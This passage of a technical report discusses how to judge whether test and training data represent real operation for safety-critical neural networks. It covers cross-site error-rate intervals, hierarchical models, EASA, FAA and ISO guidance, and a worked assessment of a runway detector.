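The detector trained in Germany found most of the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. Wang and colleagues note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long, while Germany's was a 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. Lidar records only the sides of a car that face it, so the network estimates the hidden length from the cars in its training data. A car in Germany and one in the United States can look alike from behind but differ in length, so the correct box for the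 same input can depend on the country. Weighting the German results by American road types or weather would not reveal this difference.

Sensors also mattered. Waymo's lidar returned about ten times as many points per car as the lidar used for nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. A detector trained on nuScenes scored no better on nuScenes (38.1) than on Lyft's data from California (38.2), which suggests that sparse lidar data limited its results on nuScenes.

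### Predicting the error rate at a new site

Suppose ten hospitals each test a network on 1,000 random images and find error rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2%. The mean is 1.0% and the standard deviation between sites, $s$, is 0.6%. For $n$ sites, the 95% intervals for the mean and for one new site are

$$\bar\lambda \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}},$$

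where $t$ is 2.26 for ten sites. The mean over all such hospitals is therefore between about 0.6% and 1.4%, but the rate at an eleventh hospital could be as high as 2.4%. A developer who quotes the first interval to that hospital understates its risk. Testing 100 hospitals would narrow the interval for the mean to 0.9–1.1%, yet the upper limit for a new one would fall only to 2.2%, because hospitals really do differ.

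The lower limit for the new hospital is −0.4%, which is impossible, so the normal distribution fits poorly. If the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution instead, the interval is 0.2% to 3.7%. Ten sites are too few to establish which distribution is right, so the developer should report both intervals.

The calculation also treats each hospital's measured rate as exact. With 1,000 images per hospital and a true rate of 1%, chance gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a true spread between sites of about 0.5 percentage points, and the upper limit under the normal approximation becomes 2.2%. With 275 images per hospital, chance could account for the entire measured spread.

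A hierarchical model makes this correction as part of the estimate. It assumes that each site's true rate comes from a shared distribution and that the site's test results vary randomly around that rate. Estimates for sites with little data then move towards the overall mean. Here, the estimate for the worst hospital would fall from 2.2% to about 1.9%.

### Whether a single profile exists

The differences between departments at Mount Sinai suggest a more basic objection, that a system has no single operational profile to estimate. Each department in a hospital or district in a city has its own mix of inputs. An average depends on which of them the engineer includes, so a rate of 1.0% may reflect the choice of sites more than the use of the system.

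The usual reply adds a distribution over sites. If $\pi(s)$ is the probability of site $s$, then

$$p(x) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,p(x\mid s)$$

is again a single distribution, and departments or districts can form another level within it. The engineer must decide whether $\pi$ counts sites or inputs. If the hospital with the 2.2% rate supplied half of all images and the other nine shared the rest equally, the error rate per image would be 1.5%, although the average hospital's would still be 1.0%.

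The reply holds only if the tested sites resemble a random sample of the sites where people will use the system. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may have newer scanners and more research staff than the rest. Sites that supplied training data are not a fair sample either, even if the developer chose them at random. *WILDS* treats wildlife cameras as "roughly interchangeable" because it divides many camera locations randomly between training and testing. Even so, a network trained on photographs from some of the cameras scored 47.0, averaged over species, on new photographs from those cameras and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras.

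If the sample of sites is suitable, the reply works for a developer who wants to predict the total number of errors. It is much less useful to a patient, who usually goes to one hospital and faces that hospital's error rate.

### Choosing a response

An engineer can respond to these differences in four main ways.

| Response | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate profile for each site | Data from every site | Only those sites |
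| A hierarchical model | A fair sample of sites | A new site, with a wide range |
| A worst case | Stated limits on how sites can differ | Every site within the limits |
| Local validation | A labelled sample from the new site | That site at the time of the test |

A developer can estimate a worst case without a random sample of sites. For the pedestrian detector in the earlier examples, the developer could state that dry nights supply at most 30% of objects and night rain at most 10%. The miss rate is highest when both shares are at their limits, which is the second operator's mix and gives 0.86%. If another camera could raise every miss rate by half, the upper bound becomes 1.29%. These limits need justification, and if they are wide enough to include every conceivable site, the bound may be too high to be useful.

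*WILDS* tried a method that minimises the error at the training hospital where the error is highest. Accuracy at the new hospital was 68.4% with this method, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. The method can only protect against differences that appear among the three training hospitals.

Local validation catches differences in frequency, equipment and labels together, if the site draws its images at random and labels them by its own rules. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that a network's error rate is below 2%. With 150 images, it can accept no errors, and a network with a true error rate of 1% would pass only 22% of the time. With 1,000 images, it can accept up to 12 errors, and the same network would pass 79% of the time. Combining the local result with a hierarchical model could reduce the number of images needed, but this relies on the new hospital resembling the earlier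 ones, which the test is partly meant to check.

A local result also becomes out of date. The spread between ten hospitals tested in the same year does not show what a later change affecting all of them would do. Public image collections seldom separate differences between sites from changes over time. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) notes that the wildlife photographs differ in both time and region, which makes it hard to attribute the lower score to either. A hospital can separate the two by keeping a fixed set of labelled images and testing a new random sample every few months. If it replaces a scanner, it can scan the same slides on the old and new machines to separate the effect of the equipment from any change in the patients.

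## What aviation and automotive guidance asks of the data

Before an aircraft or a car with a neural network enters service, its developer usually has to convince an authority or an independent assessor that the data suit the intended use. Aviation guidance on this is more detailed than automotive guidance, though most of it is still provisional.

The main document is Issue 02 of the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Many of its objectives come with suggested ways to meet them, called "anticipated" means of compliance. The objectives are not law, but *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA already uses them to set conditions for individual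 early applications.

EASA is preparing formal rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the first proposal to 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as a response to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. Article 10 of the act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would incorporate the general framework into the regulations for each aviation domain.

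EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly drafting a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude assurance levels A and B, the two highest, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

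### Completeness and representativeness in EASA's guidance

EASA asks for data that is complete relative to a specification and representative of real use. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently "covers the entire space of the operational design domain", where the applicant's own data quality requirements define what is sufficient. It is representative if "the distribution of its key characteristics is similar to the actual input state space".

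EASA also defines the ODD more broadly than SAE and ISO do, including the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range. Under this definition, the airport coach and the delivery van would need different ODDs. This is an improvement, but if an applicant guesses the frequencies, the dataset can match the ODD and still differ from operation.

The following objectives concern the mix of data:

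- DA-04: write requirements for completeness, representativeness and the independence of the datasets.
- DM-06: pay attention to the completeness and representativeness of the training, validation and test sets.
- DM-07: verify the data against the requirements.
- DM-08: confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD with the necessary level of both properties.
- LM-16: confirm that the evaluation of the trained network covers all pairs of ODD parameters.

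None of them sets a numerical limit. To assess the data's completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each. The final report of MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on approving machine learning, suggests another method (EASA, 2024). Engineers reduce the data to two or three dimensions and plot them, then thin out dense clusters and fill empty spaces until the points are spread evenly.

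An evenly spread dataset can be unrepresentative. For representativeness, EASA wants data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently". Suppose an aircraft approaches a 45-metre-wide runway at constant speed, filming it with a camera whose focal length is 2,000 pixels. The runway appears 15 pixels wide from 6 km away and 90 pixels wide from 1 km. The aircraft spends 60% of the time between those two points beyond 3 km, where the runway is less than 30 pixels wide, but a dataset spread evenly over apparent widths would have only 20% of its images there. As with the van's data, the applicant may need both an even dataset and a random sample.

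### Attempts to put a number on representativeness

For single parameters such as altitude or brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test. This test is stricter with larger datasets, so an applicant could pass just by collecting less data. If 10% of landings happen at night, a set of 1,000 images with 11.8% at night passes at the usual 5% significance level, while a set of a million with 10.1% at night fails.

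In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) also find the test unsuitable for large datasets. They propose a procedure that starts by choosing a target distribution for each parameter. Engineers take the distribution from the first available source in this order: real data, reference simulations, an assumption based on physics, and expert knowledge or existing standards. If none is available, they flag the parameter as undefined.

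They then calculate the KL divergence between the target shares $P(c)$ and the dataset's shares $Q(c)$:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

Stefani and colleagues rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, below 0.30 as moderate and below 0.50 as poor, and anything higher fails. They present these limits as engineering guidance because EASA has none. An empty category would make the divergence infinite, so they assign it a share of one in a million.

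Here is how the first operator's two test sets would score, using natural logarithms.

| Test set | Divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, a third of the objects from each condition | 0.74 | Fail |
| Dry, with no night rain | 0.08 | Good |
| Dry, with a floor of one in a billion | 0.15 | Moderate |

The dry set gets a good rating although it has no night rain, the condition that causes about a fifth of this operator's misses. The rating also changes with an arbitrary floor. However, Stefani and colleagues follow this step with a separate check for missing combinations, which should reveal the omission.

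The two checks can still miss a wrong proportion for a combination of conditions. The divergence check compares parameters one at a time, so a test set with the right shares of night and rain has zero divergence on both. If rainy nights make up 2% of operation but the set has only one such image, it still passes the completeness check because the pair is present, unless the applicant requires a minimum count.

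### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it contains no detailed certification rules, and the FAA settles new questions through individual projects. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and provide evidence. One is "data completeness", meaning that the data cover the domain of valid inputs. The list does not name representativeness, but it includes the expected error in use, which depends on the mix of inputs.

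An early project involved a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the ODD, the collection and curation of the data, and the test results, and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance. The network replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any input. Nobody can do that for an arbitrary camera image, so the project is a limited precedent for vision systems.

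### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, uses exposure to help decide how rigorous development must be. Exposure classes run from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). An annex suggests classifying situations that last some time by their share of operating time, with less than 1% for E2, 1–10% for E3 and more than 10% for E4. Rain would be E3 for the coach, at 3% of its driving time, and E4 for the van, at 34%.

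These bands are too wide for calculating a failure rate. If a detector misses 5% of objects in an E3 condition, and objects are as common there as elsewhere, the condition adds between 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Splitting a condition into narrower ones also lowers the exposure of each, and ISO 26262 warns against reducing the required rigour in this way.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any fault, such as a detector failing to recognise a pedestrian. Developers must show that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable, and they set and justify their own validation targets. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. It covers the whole life of a dataset and treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties for the developer to specify.

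UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems. Manufacturers must declare the conditions in which the system operates, and authorities audit and test its behaviour. The regulation does not prescribe the mix of training data.

| Document | What it asks for | Reference | Numerical limit for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Completeness and representativeness | ODD and actual inputs | None |
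| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Data quality requirements | ODD | Not final |
| The FAA's characteristics | Completeness | Valid inputs | Left to the applicant |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Completeness and representativeness | The developer's requirements | Left to the developer |
| ISO 21448 | Evidence on known and unknown scenarios | Intended use | Left to the developer |
| ISO 26262 | Exposure to hazardous situations | Operating time or frequency | Bands for exposure only |
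| UN Regulation No. 157 | A declaration of operating conditions | The system's limits | None |

### Assessing a runway detector

A company that wants approval for a detector that finds the runway in camera images and helps pilots check their approach first has to translate the conditions of a landing into properties of an image. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) does this for a vision-based landing system, following the draft of ED-324. The method projects the geometry of the landing onto the image, adds concepts from domain experts, and derives data quality requirements from both. If no dataset can meet these requirements, engineers may have to revise the operational design domain (ODD) or the design.

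The next table lists the evidence the company might present under EASA's objectives, with questions an assessor could ask.

| Evidence | Objective | Question |
|---|---|---|
| ODD parameters, such as runway size and contrast in the image | DA-03 | Which visible features have no parameter, such as worn markings or snow beside the runway? |
| Target frequencies from flight records and weather reports | DA-04 | Do they describe landings in which pilots will use the system? |
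| Image counts for each range and pair of parameters | DM-07, LM-16 | How many different landings and airports does each count include? |
| Comparison of the test set with the target frequencies | DM-07 | Did the company choose the method and limit before it saw the result? |
| Separation of training and test data | DM-07 | Do images from one landing appear in both? |
| Error rate on the test set | LM-09 | Is it per image or per landing, and for what mix of conditions? |

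The company reports 120,000 test images. They come from 1,200 landings, 30 at each airport, so there are at most 1,200 independent observations. Half of all landings in operation take place at the five busiest airports, which supplied only an eighth of the recordings. The detector loses the runway in 0.5% of landings at those five and 2% elsewhere. The unweighted failure rate is therefore 1.8%, but the rate in operation is 1.25%. Weighting corrects the estimate but reduces the effective sample size from 1,200 landings to 525.

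EASA wants the test set to be independent of the training data, with "no common data point" between them. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart meet that condition even though they are almost identical. The definition of independence also requires "a certain level of statistical independence" but does not specify how much. The assessor should insist that all images from one landing stay in the same set. If the company hopes to add airports later, the assessor should also ask for results at airports that supplied no training data. When an airport is added, EASA expects the applicant to collect data that reflects any change in the ODD and to verify the data again, but the data quality requirements can stay the same.

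### Whether training data should match operation

*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) argues that training data must be representative for a network to learn the behaviour expected in operation. Developers must justify any difference and assess its effects. EASA also asks for the training, validation and test datasets to be representative. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector with automatic braking, instead groups its data requirements under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

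The argument for adding rare cases is that ordinary training can give them too little weight. It minimises $\sum_c q_c L_c$, where $q_c$ is the share of training images showing condition $c$ and $L_c$ is the average loss in that condition. If the training shares equal the operational shares $p_c$, a condition that supplies one image in 10,000 hardly affects this sum, even if errors there are deadly. If an error in condition $c$ causes harm $h_c$, the sum to minimise is closer to $\sum_c p_c h_c L_c$, so the training shares should be proportional to $p_c h_c$.

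For the first operator, suppose an error is five times as harmful on a dry night as by day, and 20 times as harmful in night rain. Weighting by harm would then give a training mix of 58% day, 29% dry night and 13% night rain, which differs from both the operational mix and a balanced one. This is a starting point, since a condition that is hard to learn may need more images than this weighting gives it. The extra images also have to show different scenes, because copying ten images of night rain a hundred times gives them more weight but adds no new information.

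The argument for making training data match operation is that the training mix affects the network's confidence. Suppose half the image patches in training contain a pedestrian, but only one in 1,000 does in operation. If a patch's appearance is 20 times as likely when a pedestrian is present as when none is, a network well calibrated on the training mix gives it a score of about 95%. In operation, the probability that the patch contains a pedestrian is only about 2%. Without a correction, the system would brake far too often when no pedestrian is there. Engineers can correct the score if they know both mixes, or choose the braking threshold using data with operational frequencies.

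Matching also matters for EASA's objective LM-04, which calls for a limit on the difference between the error in development and the error in use. One formula in the concept paper gives this limit as

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{VC}}\log(2n/d_{\text{VC}}) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the limit fails, and $d_{\text{VC}}$ measures the flexibility of the type of network. The formula assumes that training examples and future inputs come from the same distribution, so it does not cover operation if the developer has added extra rare cases. But it is of little use for large networks anyway. With a $d_{\text{VC}}$ of one million, ten million images and a $\delta$ of 5%, the limit is 55 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large and allows applicants to derive one from test data instead.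 With 10,000 independent test images, a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 1.2 percentage points, regardless of how the developer chose the training data.

Training and test sets can therefore reasonably differ. The training set only has to produce a good network, which testing can check. A test set used to estimate a failure rate must match the mix of conditions in operation, or have known weights that correct for the difference. EASA also wants tests on rare and adverse conditions, and suggests adding synthetic images from the edge of the flight envelope. Developers should report those results separately, because adding them to the representative test set would change the failure rate measured on it.

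### Representativeness of raw images

Matching the frequencies of labelled conditions doesn't show that the images are representative. EASA concedes that checking parameters may be "too shallow" for images and that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds". For example, two test sets could have the same mix of airports, weather and runway sizes, but only one might include construction work beside the runway.

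EASA suggests, among other things, a program that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The program should return a high probability for suitable datasets and a low one for unsuitable ones. Passing this check proves little unless the unsuitable datasets resemble problems that could occur in operation. An assessor could ask the company to replace 5% of a suitable dataset with images of construction work, snow-covered ground or an unlisted airport, and see whether the program detects each change, though this wouldn't show whether it detects changes nobody thought to test.

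A sampling procedure can provide better evidence than a comparison of finished datasets. EASA mentions random and stratified sampling and expects applicants to ensure that the sampling is representative. The company could fit its camera to aircraft in ordinary service, without showing the detector's output to the pilots, and draw landings at random from the complete flight records. Backgrounds would then appear about as often as they do in operation, and nobody would need to describe them. The assessor would check the list of landings, the random selection and the reasons for missing recordings.

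Missing recordings can undermine even a good procedure. If the company selects 1,000 landings but has no usable images from 80 of them, and the detector succeeds in the other 920, the failure rate in the full sample could be anywhere from zero to 8%. The true figure depends on why the images are missing. Losses from a full memory card are probably harmless, but ice on the lens could also have made the detector fail. None of the guidance documents sets a limit for such losses. To assess whether a dataset is complete, EASA draws on MLEAP's findings and recommends a case-by-case assessment with several methods and extensive expert judgement. Raw images will need at least as thorough an assessment.
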